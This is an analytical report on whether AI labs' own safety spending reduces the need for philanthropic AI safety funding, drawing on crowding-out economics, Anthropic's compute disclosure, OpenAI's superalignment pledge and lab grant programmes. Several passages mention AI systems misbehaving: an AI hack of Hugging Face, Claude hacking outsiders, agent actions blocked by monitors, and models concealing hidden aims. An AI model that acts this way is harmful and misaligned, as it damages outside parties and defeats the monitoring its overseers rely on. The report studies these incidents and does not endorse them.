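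Whether the grant narrows the funding gap then depends on the substitution rate. If the $1 million pays entirely for work donors would otherwise have had to fund, need falls by $1 million and the gap narrows by $384,000. If only half of it does, need falls by $500,000 and the gap widens by $116,000. Both figures assume that the donors the non-profit no longer approaches spend their money outside AI safety. Andreoni and Payne note that some of the donations one charity loses may go to others, in which case the field loses less than the grantee does.

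On these estimates, charities that kept up their fundraising would also have kept their donations, so a funder could limit crowding-out by making a grant conditional on the charity raising some new money elsewhere. Coefficient Giving has occasionally offered formal one-to-one matches to encourage grantees to find other donors.

The comparison with AI safety is weak in two respects. First, most people who give to a housing charity don't know how much it receives from the government, whereas a professional funder can ask a safety group for its full budget. Direct crowding out could therefore be much larger than among ordinary donors, who on these estimates gave slightly more after a charity received a grant. Second, a lab's spending on its own researchers doesn't pass through a charity, so it gives no charity a reason to fundraise less. It could displace donations only by changing what donors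 think still needs their money.

### How donors see the other payment

A laboratory experiment shows how much donors' perceptions can matter. In *An experimental test of the crowding out hypothesis*, Eckel, Grossman and Johnston (2005) asked each participant to choose a charity from a list, and split $20 between the participant and the charity. Some participants started with $18 and their charity with $2, while others started with $15 and their charity with $5. All participants could then give some of their share to the charity.

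Someone who wants the charity to end up with $6 will give $4 in the $18 group but only $1 in the $15 group. The extra $3 the charity starts with in the $15 group displaces $3 of giving, which is complete crowding out.

The researchers told some participants only how the money had been divided. They told others that the $20 had been theirs and that the charity's share was a tax on it. Both groups faced the same choices and payoffs, but crowding out was close to zero in the first group and nearly 100% in the second. IZA World of Labor's *Does government spending crowd out voluntary labor and donations* also concludes that tax-financed contributions largely displace giving in laboratory experiments.

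The neutrality result, that moving money among givers leaves total giving unchanged, therefore described behaviour well when people felt that the charity's money had been their own. Outside donors do not feel this way about Google DeepMind's safety budget, so the plain description fits them better, which suggests little direct displacement. Lab employees who own shares may be an exception, because shareholders bear part of the cost of the company's safety spending and these employees may reasonably feel that they have already contributed.

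Foundations may not behave like either group, because participants in the experiment were dividing $20, while foundation staff have to justify where millions of dollars would do the most good. If a lab starts paying for an interpretability project, a grant officer who cares only about the result could withdraw the foundation's entire grant, however the lab's money is described. That would be complete crowding out for the project, but it would not necessarily harm the field, because the foundation could move the money to treaty verification or other work that labs neglect.

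The figures of zero and 100% also can't simply be carried over to another setting, because in the warm-glow model crowding out varies with how much the charity already provides. A donor might react differently to a lab's first $1 million for a neglected topic than to its hundredth.

### Does public research money displace private research?

Biomedicine offers evidence on whether companies do less research when someone else funds it. In *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019) examined whether companies patented more in research areas that received more money from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US government funder of medical research. They linked 153,076 NIH grants from 1980 to 2005 with patents granted up to 2012.

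Promising areas attract both public and private money, so the researchers needed differences in funding that were unrelated to promise. They found them in the NIH's funding rules. Scientific committees rank the applications in their own subject. Each institute, such as the National Cancer Institute, then funds applications from many committees in order of those rankings until its budget runs out. An application's chance of funding therefore depends partly on the other applications its committee ranks.

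In the paper's stylised example, two areas of cancer research each have five applications close to the cutoff, all asking for $2 million. Each area could expect $5 million by chance. One gets $4 million for two applications and the other gets $6 million for three, although their applications have the same average scores. Azoulay and colleagues used windfalls like the second area's extra $1 million to estimate the effect of additional funding.

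An extra $10 million of NIH money produced about 2.7 additional private-sector patents in related research areas, or 3.6 by a simpler method with statistical controls. The count included patents that didn't cite NIH-funded work, so it would not have risen if public money had only paid for research companies would have done anyway. At least half of the additional patents were for diseases the grant wasn't meant to address.

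The preferred estimate is statistically significant only at the 10% level, and its 95% range just reaches zero. Patents also measure companies' output, not their spending. Azoulay and colleagues point out that patenting could rise even if private investment fell, for example because public research helped companies choose better projects. The result is therefore evidence against complete crowding out of private innovation, but it doesn't show whether companies spent less of their own money.

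A donor's grant for AI safety may not simply replace a lab's own work. Publicly available research on how models deceive their users could give a lab new ideas to test, and people trained on a foundation's grant could continue the work at a company. The identical-work model, in which every donated dollar displaces a company dollar, omits both effects.

Drug companies, however, can patent what they build on public science and charge for it. An AI lab that extends a published safety method may earn nothing from it if rivals can copy the extension. The lab might instead use the research to make a more capable product, which would count as a success on a measure equivalent to the patent count even if it did nothing for safety.

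The NIH windfalls were also surprises, so companies could not cut their plans in advance, as a lab could if it heard of a foundation's programme before setting its own budget. The benefits in medicine also took a long time to appear. Only about 20% of NIH grants awarded between 1980 and 1985 had produced research cited in a patent within ten years, although the share was rising towards 40% for grants from the early 1990s. Benefits that take ten years to arrive would be of little use to a donor who expects dangerous AI systems within five.

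### Research that pays off late

Companies may neglect some research even when public money doesn't push them out. Budish, Roin and Williams (2013), in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research*, examined whether companies neglect cancer drugs that take a long time to test. A company usually has to show that its drug helps patients live longer, which takes more time when patients are likely to survive for years anyway. For example, a privately sponsored trial for advanced prostate cancer took 3 years, while a trial for early prostate cancer, funded by the National Cancer Institute, took 18 years.

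The researchers compared clinical trials from 1973 to 2011 across 201 groups of patients, defined by type of cancer and how far it had spread. Groups with a five-year survival rate ten percentage points higher had 8.7% fewer trials. There were nearly 12,000 trials for patients whose cancer had spread to distant organs, about 6,000 for patients with localised cancer, and fewer than 500 aimed at preventing cancer.

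Evidence from blood cancers suggests that the pattern in other cancers comes from the long wait for results, not from early cancers being scientifically harder to treat. Regulators often accept a change in blood or bone marrow as evidence that a blood cancer drug works, without waiting for survival data. Among blood cancers, those with high survival rates did not have fewer trials.

Society also prefers quick results, so fewer long trials do not by themselves show a market failure. Budish and colleagues therefore compared private trials with public ones. A ten-point rise in survival was associated with 8.6% fewer publicly financed trials and roughly 13% fewer privately financed ones. Public bodies paid for nearly all of the roughly 120 trials that lasted more than 20 years and had a known sponsor. Sponsorship data were missing for about half of all trials, but this would bias the comparison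 only if the missing data were related to survival.

The researchers estimated that Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because of long waits for results. This rough estimate assumes that testing could have been as quick as it is for blood cancers. Williams told MIT News that the finding does not mean private firms are "doing anything wrong", given their incentives.

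If AI companies behave similarly, then even as they grow, donors will still have to fund most of the safety research that becomes useful only with much more capable systems. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) makes the related argument that exploratory safety research is probably undersupplied, partly because of its high upfront costs. That argument rests on economic theory and has no measurement behind it like the one for cancer.

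The cancer estimates depend partly on patents, which matter much less for AI safety. Drug companies usually file a patent before clinical trials begin, so a longer trial leaves fewer years of protected sales. Budish and colleagues could not tell how much of the effect came from patents and how much from companies being too impatient.

Impatience alone may also be a weaker obstacle in AI, where a late payoff could arrive in two years instead of 18. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a two-year delay reduces a payoff's present value by 17%, and an 18-year delay by 82%. A lab racing its rivals might be far more impatient than that rate implies. If labs aren't, the better explanation for neglected safety research may be that a company captures so little of the benefit, however soon it arrives.

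The example of blood cancers also suggests that donors could usefully fund an early test that reliably predicts whether a method would keep future AI systems safe. Such a test could make companies more willing to work on the method, because they would learn sooner whether it worked. The test would have to track safety closely, as blood counts track survival, because one that a model could pass while remaining dangerous would attract company money to the wrong research.

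### Corporate money and what researchers study

Companies can also affect the need for philanthropy by changing which questions researchers work on. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that frontier AI research has shifted from universities to industry, and that corporate research concentrates on alignment, testing and other work done before a model's release more than on problems that appear afterwards, such as bias. The paper attributes this to the profit motive. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) says that companies may avoid studying or publicising harms that could hurt sales or invite regulation.

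Both papers use a broader idea of safety than preventing severe harm. Companies' preference for alignment and testing is partly good news for a donor concerned with severe harm, since much of the work that donor wants done is in those areas. The substitution rate may be higher for alignment and testing than for monitoring how people misuse models after release.

This evidence describes what companies choose to study but doesn't show that their money changes what universities study. The labs' preference for work with early payoffs could produce the same pattern even if their funding had no influence on professors. Isolating that influence would require comparing academics who received company grants with similar academics who didn't.

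### What a measurement in AI safety would require

The NIH method could in principle work for safety grants. A company or foundation that scores applications could compare how much groups just above and just below its cutoff raised from other funders over the next few years. Records of how many proposals the groups sent out would show whether any drop in donations came from donors pulling back or from the groups doing less fundraising.

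Sample size would be a serious problem. Azoulay and colleagues had 14,085 observations of research areas over time, and the range around their main estimate still reached zero. AI safety has far fewer grants, and Coefficient Giving provides so much of the money that one change in its strategy could hide the effect a researcher was trying to detect.

In-house spending would be even harder to study, because no cutoff separates labs that receive a safety budget from labs that don't. The hurricane problem also applies here. An alarming new model could lead Anthropic to hire more safety researchers and donors to give more in the same month. The two increases would look like crowding in even if Anthropic's spending had discouraged some donations.

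## What AI companies spend on safety themselves

Frontier labs don't appear to publish their safety budgets in dollars. Outsiders have to estimate them from computing power, staff numbers and publications, and only the information on computing power is sufficient to calculate a dollar figure.

### Anthropic's 6%

In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that about 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development in the week of July 13–20 went to safety research, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Anthropic released the figure in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, along with data on how much of its AI research its model Claude carries out and how closely the company oversees its AI agents.

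Wheatley (2026) reported in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic tracks compute partly because it is one of the easiest inputs to AI research to verify. Verification would help enforce the coordinated slowdown of frontier AI that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a few days earlier.

The 6% figure is based on a narrow definition of safety research. It excludes work that makes models both safer and more capable, as well as the compute that runs safety classifiers, which are programs that screen what users ask and what models answer. Anthropic therefore calls the figure conservative. The company adds that safety research usually needs much less compute than training a frontier model, so the share of compute does not represent the whole effort. For example, a small team can spend months probing a finished model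 for signs of deception while using a tiny fraction of the chips that trained it.

A second figure from the same week fits this explanation. Anthropic found that safety accounted for about 12% of the compute used for research that AI itself carried out. An agent that writes code or analyses results does roughly what a human researcher does, so 12% may be closer to safety's share of the labour. The figure could also reflect agents being better suited to safety projects than to Anthropic's other research.

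One week is a short sample. If a large training run had doubled Anthropic's research compute the week after, and its safety teams had used the same amount as before, their share would have dropped to 3%.

### An estimate in dollars

The July week falls in the third quarter of 2026. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, published by Epoch AI, that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure that quarter. Estimating safety spending also requires knowing how much of that went to research. The best guide in Anthropic's accounts is the share that did not go to serving paying customers, which was at least 73% in the first half of 2026 but covers more than research.

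In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) give a hypothetical example of the disclosure they would like labs to make, in which 64% of a lab's compute goes to capabilities research, 4% to other research, 4% to safety classifiers and 19% to customers. These numbers are consistent with Anthropic's figure, since other research gets about 6% of the example's research compute.

The table applies Anthropic's 6% to four possible research shares. All the results are estimates.

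| Research share of compute spending | Where the share comes from | Safety compute in the quarter | Annual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | Assumption | $200m | $0.8bn |
| One half | Assumption | $300m | $1.2bn |
| 68% | Larsen and Dean's example | $410m | $1.6bn |
| 73% | All compute not used for paying customers, if 73% is exact | $440m | $1.8bn |

These estimates assume that the July week was typical and that compute costs the same whatever Anthropic uses it for. They exclude salaries. Even so, the lowest estimate is 25 times the $32 million a year at which McAleese valued four companies' safety teams in 2023. The difference in methods can't account for most of the gap. The lowest estimate is also more than 40% of what Manifund expects all the main safety donors to give in 2026.

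Anthropic's safety spending has saved donors less than $800 million, however. A lab with plenty of chips will use them freely. If it spends $10 million of compute testing a method on its largest model, when a non-profit could have learned nearly as much from a smaller public model for $1 million, its spending replaces $1 million of donations, a substitution rate of 0.1. If that rate held for all of Anthropic's safety compute, which the middle estimate puts at $1.2 billion a year, donors would save $120 million a year. They would save nothing on research into the internals of models Anthropic hasn't released, because only Anthropic can do that work and donors could not have paid an outsider for it.

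Growth increases the amount AI companies spend on safety without changing its share of their spending. Anthropic's compute spending is increasing fourfold a year. If half of it goes to research and 6% of that to safety, another year of this growth would raise quarterly safety compute from $300 million to $1.2 billion, and other research compute from $4.7 billion to $18.8 billion. Donors would be needed less if the number of safety problems grew more slowly than spending on capabilities. If each new generation of models brought problems in proportion to the money spent on it, a constant 6% would leave the labs' safety teams about as far behind as they are now.

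OpenAI and Google DeepMind do not appear to have published a comparable percentage, which matters because even one percentage point could be a large sum. If half of the $50 billion that OpenAI expects to spend on compute in 2026 is for research, spending 1% of that half on safety would come to $250 million, more than 40% of what Manifund's funders gave in 2025.

### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023, OpenAI promised a far larger share, saying it would devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to working out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. It set up a "superalignment" team, led by co-founder and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and safety researcher Jan Leike, to solve the problem within four years.

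Fortune reported in May 2024, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that the team never got close to 20% and that OpenAI repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. According to the same report, OpenAI had never made clear whether the pledge meant 20% of its compute each year, 5% each year for four years, or very little until the last year. Sutskever and Leike both resigned that month. Leike wrote that the team had been struggling for compute and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team, and Leike moved to Anthropic to lead similar research.

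Even if OpenAI had kept the pledge, it would have become a small share of the company's compute, because it covered only a fifth of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Josh You estimates that OpenAI's compute spending triples each year, which would make it 27 times as high in 2026 as in 2023. If the compute secured by July 2023 equaled one year's spending at the time, a fifth of it, spread evenly over four years, would come to about 0.2% of OpenAI's compute in 2026. Delivering the entire pledge in 2026 would have taken less than 1%.

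The 6% of research compute that Anthropic devotes to safety is between 2% and about 4% of its total compute, depending on how much of the total goes to research. Although its headline percentage is smaller, Anthropic is probably devoting a larger share of its current compute to safety than OpenAI's pledge would have required by now. OpenAI may also spend more than its old pledge implied.

OpenAI has reorganised its safety staff several times since. In October 2024 it closed a team that advised on readiness for highly capable AI, and in February 2026 it closed a small team focused on the company's mission. Each time it moved some staff to other groups, and it has continued to publish alignment research. Closing a team shows that its leaders have lost influence, but spending on the team's area of work could rise or fall afterwards.

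OpenAI's shortfall on its 20% pledge explains why some researchers want more than voluntary announcements. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that labs regularly report how much compute they use for AI research, safety research and outside customers, and that independent auditors check the reports. This system would have exposed OpenAI's shortfall within months if the pledge had specified what the 20% was a percentage of.

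### Counting people

In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (March 2026), the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson made a rough estimate of the companies' staffing and concluded that the people working on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. Olson wrote that investment in their jobs looks like "a rounding error" compared with the money spent on making systems more powerful.

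An airliner on that route carries a few hundred passengers. If there were 300 such people and each cost $1 million a year, an invented but generous figure, they would cost $300 million a year in total. That is well below even the lowest estimate of what Anthropic alone spends on safety compute in a year. Labs may therefore spend most of their safety budgets on compute, although safety research uses little compute by industry standards.

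A headcount of safety staff depends heavily on who qualifies. An engineer who spends two days a week fixing dangerous behaviour in a coding agent could count as zero, two-fifths or one. Olson's standard, which counts people focused on safety, would probably exclude that engineer, and would exclude most of the staff who guard a lab's models against theft.

AI agents are also making staff numbers less informative. In August 2026 Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work, up from less than 1% in February, according to IT之家. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from general instructions while people supervised. A safety team of 50 whose agents do a quarter of the work could do as much as 67 people without agents. Headcounts would not show that increase, or faster progress by the colleagues building more capable models.

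Headcount still matters for part of the donors' question because people are harder to replace than chips. Labs, universities and non-profits share a pool of only a few hundred specialists.

### Counting publications

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (January 2026) examined 59 posts from OpenAI's blog between 2016 and 2025, 86 from Anthropic's between 2021 and 2025, and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, which begins in 2023. The study used a Google language model to estimate from each title the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. It then classified each item as safety or not and fitted a trend for each company.

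| Company | Items | Trend in safety's share |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 59 blog posts | Rising |
| Google DeepMind | 233 papers | Rising slightly |
| Anthropic | 86 blog posts | Falling clearly |

Anthropic's decline surprised the study's author, because the company has a reputation for being the most concerned with safety. But the numbers are small, and the 90% confidence intervals for the three companies overlap or nearly do.

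There are also good reasons to doubt that the decline is real. Anthropic puts much of its alignment research on a separate website that the study didn't cover, including its work on "subliminal learning", in which one model passes traits to another through seemingly unrelated data. Levels, like trends, are hard to compare across companies, because DeepMind's list consists of research papers, including many on science unrelated to language models, while the other two lists consist of posts that a company chose to put on its blog.

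Secrecy distorts the shares even more, because labs rarely publish research that would help rivals build better models. If a lab completes 20 safety projects and 80 capability projects in a year, and publishes all of the safety projects but only 10 of the others, safety makes up two-thirds of its publications but a fifth of its research. If the lab does the same mix of research the next year but publishes 30 capability projects to attract customers, safety's share of its publications falls to 40%. The study suggests a similar explanation for Anthropic, whose product teams may simply be publicising more of their work.

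A donor would learn more from the number of useful safety results each lab publishes than from the share of its output they make up. Outside researchers can build on a published result without needing a grant to repeat it, but they may have to repeat unpublished work in full. The same work could therefore have a substitution rate near 1 if the company publishes it and near 0 if it doesn't. DeepMind safety researchers who know the study's author seem to find it harder to get resources or permission to publish than researchers elsewhere. This is hearsay, but permission to publish could matter as much to donors as the size of DeepMind's safety budget.

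### Which work companies choose

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap lists security, safeguards, alignment and policy as its four priorities. The company has a commercial reason to pursue each, though some reasons are stronger than others. Security protects its models, which are among its most valuable property, from theft and sabotage. Safeguards stop people from using the models to do harm, and protect the company from lawsuits and regulators. Alignment keeps the models from causing harm on their own, which also matters to customers who give an agent access to their files or bank accounts. Policy work is the hardest to sell, but rules that bind every lab would keep Anthropic from losing ground to less careful competitors.

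In October 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that safety and interpretability research has commercial value. Because this research can yield both profit and safety benefits, the labs will probably fund some of the work in both areas without philanthropic help.

Safety research can become commercially valuable. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, several of them concerned about the long-term dangers of AI, published a method for training AI systems on people's judgements of which of two behaviours was better. Labs later used it to turn language models that only continued a text into assistants that follow instructions. A donor who had paid for that research would have made models easier to steer, but also helped to create the chatbots behind the investment boom.

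Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own agents are a more recent example. One checks each action before an agent carries it out. In August 2026 it examined more than a billion decisions and blocked roughly 20,000, or about one in 47,000. Another reviews finished work, flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and passes about 50 of them to people. No foundation would have paid to run these checks on Anthropic's computers, so their running cost replaces no donations. The methods could be very useful to other labs if Anthropic publishes enough detail for them to copy.

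In December 2026 Jack Lindsey, a researcher on Anthropic's interpretability team, announced that the team would stop concentrating on a full explanation of neural networks and turn to safety work that can produce results within 18 months. The team had found it difficult to give a complete account of a model's mechanisms, but was making better progress on translating a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic already uses monitors built on such tools in production, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

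The shift resembles the drug companies' neglect of cancer trials whose results were years away, but the team's reasons may have nothing to do with profit. Anyone who expects dangerous AI within two years should prefer research that will be ready in time, so a charity with that expectation might make the same choice. Lack of progress is also a good reason to change direction.

Whatever the motive, one of the teams best equipped to pursue a complete explanation of neural networks now gives that goal less attention. Whether donors should fund this work depends on how long they think it will be before dangerous AI systems arrive. Suppose a donor sees a 40% chance that such systems are more than three years away, and is comparing a three-year project with a one-year project that would help in every case. The three-year project is useful only in that 40% of cases, so it has to be two and a half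 times as valuable when it succeeds to match the shorter one. A method that could reliably show whether a model is concealing its aims might well be that valuable, but an incremental advance in describing small circuits inside a model probably would not be.

How much safety work the labs leave undone also depends on how hard the problem is. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that Anthropic is great if its methods can solve the problems of AI safety and the world mainly needs careful operation by people who care. If the problems go well beyond that, Mowshowitz thinks things look grim for everyone. Growth in the labs' own budgets would pay for much of the work donors want done in the first case, but in the second it would pay for methods that will fail when they are most needed, and someone else would have to fund the alternatives.

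### Did the Hugging Face incident raise spending?

An AI system's hack of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, is a natural test of the thermostat argument that incidents prompt companies to do more for safety.

The companies' public statements changed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called a hack by the company's models, apparently this one, "the first security incident that I have felt very viscerally", according to Transformer's *The AI slowdown is coming*. More than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies, including senior executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, then signed a statement warning that AI capabilities could outrun people's ability to understand or control them. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement.

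There is much less evidence on spending. Anthropic's compute disclosure covers a single week, so it can't show a change, and no lab appears to have published its safety budget before and after the incident. A rise would also be hard to interpret. At fourfold annual growth, Anthropic's compute spending rises by about 41% every quarter. A lab growing at that rate could announce 40% more safety compute three months after an incident and still devote a slightly smaller share to safety than before.

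The statement asks the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for pacing AI. Economic theory predicts such a request, since a lab that invented ways to verify a slowdown would earn very little from them. Donors have no evidence yet that the incident has led labs to fund treaty verification.

A lab may also respond narrowly to an incident. If its agent breaks into another company's computers, the lab can tighten the agent's permissions, which protects the lab from the next lawsuit, or it can investigate why the model was willing to do this. The choice depends partly on how the lab explains the event. Mowshowitz describes a letter to Congress in which Anthropic wrote that other incidents, where Claude hacked outsiders, were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", not evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later withdrew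 the claim. Fixing a misconfiguration takes a few days of engineering, while correcting misaligned goals could require years of research, some of which a donor might have to fund.

A better test would track each lab's safety share for several quarters before and after an incident. In the meantime, job advertisements could help, since Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* includes a daily archive of openings at Anthropic and OpenAI. A jump in the proportion of alignment jobs within a few months of an incident would suggest a broader response than a jump in security jobs alone. However, vacancies only show that a lab intends to hire, and hiring can take a long time.

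### Ordinary development or relabelled product work

AI companies argue that safety has become part of how they build models, so no separate budget can capture it. Amodei makes a broader version of this argument in a reply, reproduced by Mowshowitz, to Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode. He says Anthropic's strategy is a "race to the top", in which showing that a lab can build AI responsibly raises the standard for the whole industry, and that this works much better if the lab is at the frontier. If he's right, some of Anthropic's ordinary commercial spending also contributes to safety, because it helps put the company at the frontier, where it has more influence on other labs.

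Amodei lists steps that cost Anthropic money and had strong safety benefits. They include supporting a California AI safety law called SB 53, using very strict filters against biological weapons, delaying a model called Mythos, declining to sell to companies based in China, and contributing 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. Few of these would appear in a safety research budget, because the largest cost of delaying a model or refusing a customer is lost revenue. If delaying a model by a month cost Anthropic a tenth of that month's revenue, it would lose about $570 million at its third-quarter rate, more than any of the estimates of its spending on safety compute for the whole quarter.

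Donors can't delay a model's release on a lab's behalf. A lab that makes this sacrifice may still reduce the need for philanthropy by giving researchers more time to study the model before millions of people use it.

Calvin's list of contrary evidence includes heavy internal use of compute to accelerate AI research, enormous deals for more computing power, and a new version of Anthropic's safety policy that drops the company's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it cannot give enough assurance about the risks. Amodei replies that the spending on compute is ordinary business that predates the call for a slowdown, and defends the policy change as necessary flexibility. He concedes that Anthropic could have handled some of the other items better. Mowshowitz accepts that the pro-safety steps came at substantial cost, but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to act in several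 cases.

Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) sets goals that extend well beyond the company's own products, including that the technical problems of AI safety are solved and that safety becomes a universal practice backed by law. A company that funded only work its customers would pay for would be unlikely to reach either goal, so they are a demanding standard for judging Anthropic's budget.

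Critics accuse AI labs of relabelling, or calling work "safety" when they would have done it anyway to sell a better product. The charge is strongest against work such as preventing a coding agent from deleting a customer's files, which a company would fund even if it had no interest in preventing severe harm. It is much weaker against filters that block help with biological weapons, because these sometimes refuse legitimate questions and annoy paying scientists.

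Anthropic's 6% is less open to this charge than its general statements are, because it excludes safety work that also improves capabilities. If half of Anthropic's compute is for research and a tenth of that goes to such work, including it raises the estimate from $300 million to $800 million a quarter. Including classifiers, at the 4% of all compute used in Larsen and Dean's example, would add another $400 million. The choice of definition can therefore change the estimate more than the unknown share of compute used for research does.

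Relabelled work may still be valuable to a donor. A method that makes agents reliable for banks may also make them less likely to do something catastrophic, and it costs philanthropy nothing. But such work replaces few donations. If the narrow $300 million had a substitution rate of 0.3 and the other $900 million a rate of 0.05 (both rates are invented for illustration), the company's $1.2 billion a quarter would save donors $135 million a quarter.

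How companies label their research will matter more if governments or the labs themselves agree to limit capabilities research. A lab now gains little beyond reputation by reporting a safety share of 12% instead of 6%, but under a limit that exempts safety research, the higher figure could let it keep thousands of chips running. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, warn that companies could adjust or redescribe their work to escape such a limit. They would rather count some harmless projects as capabilities than let work that speeds up AI pass as safety, and they suggest dropping the exemption if it proves too hard to judge what qualifies. Anthropic plans to have evaluators from several outside organisations check its figures and safety practices, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams.

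## Company money for outside safety groups

AI companies also pay universities, non-profits and small firms to work on safety. The sums are far smaller than what Anthropic alone spends on its own safety research, and the largest pledge is for computing power rather than cash.

### Grants from the labs

The AI Safety Fund, an early joint effort, started in October 2023 with just over $10 million. According to *AI Safety Fund* by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, the money came from the Forum's founding members (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) and from philanthropic partners, including the foundation Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn. The Forum doesn't say how much each gave, so the companies' share could be well under $10 million.

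The AI Safety Fund made its first grants in 2024, to researchers it had approached itself. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, the researchers could study only models that companies had already deployed. This excluded work on unreleased systems, where a warning could still delay a launch.

The second round took about a year from the call for proposals to the announcement. In December 2025, 11 groups chosen from more than 100 applicants received a little over $5 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. One of them, Apollo Research, is building monitors to catch AI agents that pursue hidden aims. About half of the projects concern biological or cyber threats.

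The fund has produced tests that labs can use. The Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* describes a set of 322 questions by the non-profit SecureBio that measure whether a model can help someone fix problems in laboratory work on viruses. A second set has about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats. Rival labs tend to underpay for tests that all of them can use, and a joint fund partly solves this by sharing the cost.

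The fund may not last. Its independent administrator, the Meridian Institute, announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum has run the fund since. Manifund found no new grantees in 2026 and thinks the fund is winding down. The Forum plans to spend what remains on narrow projects that address urgent bottlenecks. If the fund is winding down, lack of money is unlikely to be the reason, since Anthropic earns $10 million in revenue about every 80 minutes at its third-quarter pace.

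Even the groups that received grants depend mainly on other funders. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists the fund as one of five principal supporters of FAR.AI, a research non-profit that secured the commitments in 2025. If FAR.AI received an average second-round grant, about $450,000, the fund supplied about 1.5% of the total.

The Alignment Project is larger and is run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. It launched in July 2025 with £15 million from governments, companies and foundations, and the total had reached £27 million by February 2026. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the project received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. One of the funded teams, led by economists at Yale and MIT, is studying how to design rules and incentives for AI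 systems.

OpenAI gave £5.6 million ($7.5 million), about a fifth of the total. It states in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money does not influence which projects are chosen and only increases the number funded. At an average award of about £450,000, the grant covers roughly 12 projects. These are additional unless another backer would have funded them.

OpenAI's reasons for its grant are also relevant to what donors need to fund. The company acknowledges that labs have no advantage in many kinds of useful research, and it wants outsiders to pursue ideas that would still matter if today's main methods stop working. Economic theory predicts that a profit-seeking lab will spend little on such work. The grant is less than 0.1% of OpenAI's reported revenue for the third quarter of 2026, which fits that prediction fairly well.

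In February 2026, the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* promised a second round that summer. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* now says a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, although the institute expects to offer other academic grants. A university team that had planned its year around the second round would have had to find another funder.

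Two newer programmes had not announced any awards by the start of November 2026. For one of them, Google DeepMind, Google's charitable arm, Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and the British research agency ARIA invited proposals on the dangers of many AI agents interacting. They offered up to $10 million in total, in grants of up to $1 million over one or two years. Applications closed in August, and Manifund had found no announced winners by 1 November.

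The other is a $5 million fund that Mercor, which supplies AI training data, announced in September. It pays for researchers' time, model use and conference travel, and for the time of experts on Mercor's own platform. Applicants must be in the United States or Britain, and start-ups that sell training data can't apply, which rules out Mercor's competitors. The fund equals less than 1% of the funding round reported in TrustList's *Mercor raises $750 million at a $20 billion valuation*.

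### Cash, credits and promises

The headline amounts combine unrestricted money with computing power that groups can use only for experiments. They also include both grants already awarded and support that companies have offered but no one has yet received.

| Programme | Amount announced | Form | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund | Over $10m, partly from foundations | Cash grants | Two rounds awarded, none in 2026 |
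| Alignment Project | Over £27m, partly from governments and foundations | Cash and computing | Over 60 projects funded |
| Multi-agent safety call | Up to $10m, partly from foundations and government | Grants | No winners announced by 1 November |
| Mercor's fund | $5m | Costs of research and experts' time | Open to applications |
| Nvidia's British pledge | $250m over five years | Computing | Division between universities not settled in October |

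Nvidia's pledge accounts for most of the total. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026) describes the support, which averages $50 million a year, as "capacity rather than grant payments". British cloud companies will provide the capacity to institutions such as Oxford, University College London and Imperial College, according to Radar Digital's *Nvidia announces US$ 250 million for AI safety in the UK* (2026). Researchers will use some of it to test AI agents and develop ways to reduce their risks, as trend.at's *Nvidia fördert KI-Sicherheitsforschung in UK* (2026) reports.

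Some of the Alignment Project's support is also computing. The UK government's launch announcement, *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, lists up to £5 million in cloud credits from Amazon Web Services but does not make clear whether they were part of the original £15 million. Anthropic also contributed computing, according to its own post as quoted in LatestLY's *Anthropic Joins UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project* (2025). No one appears to have published the value of Anthropic's contribution.

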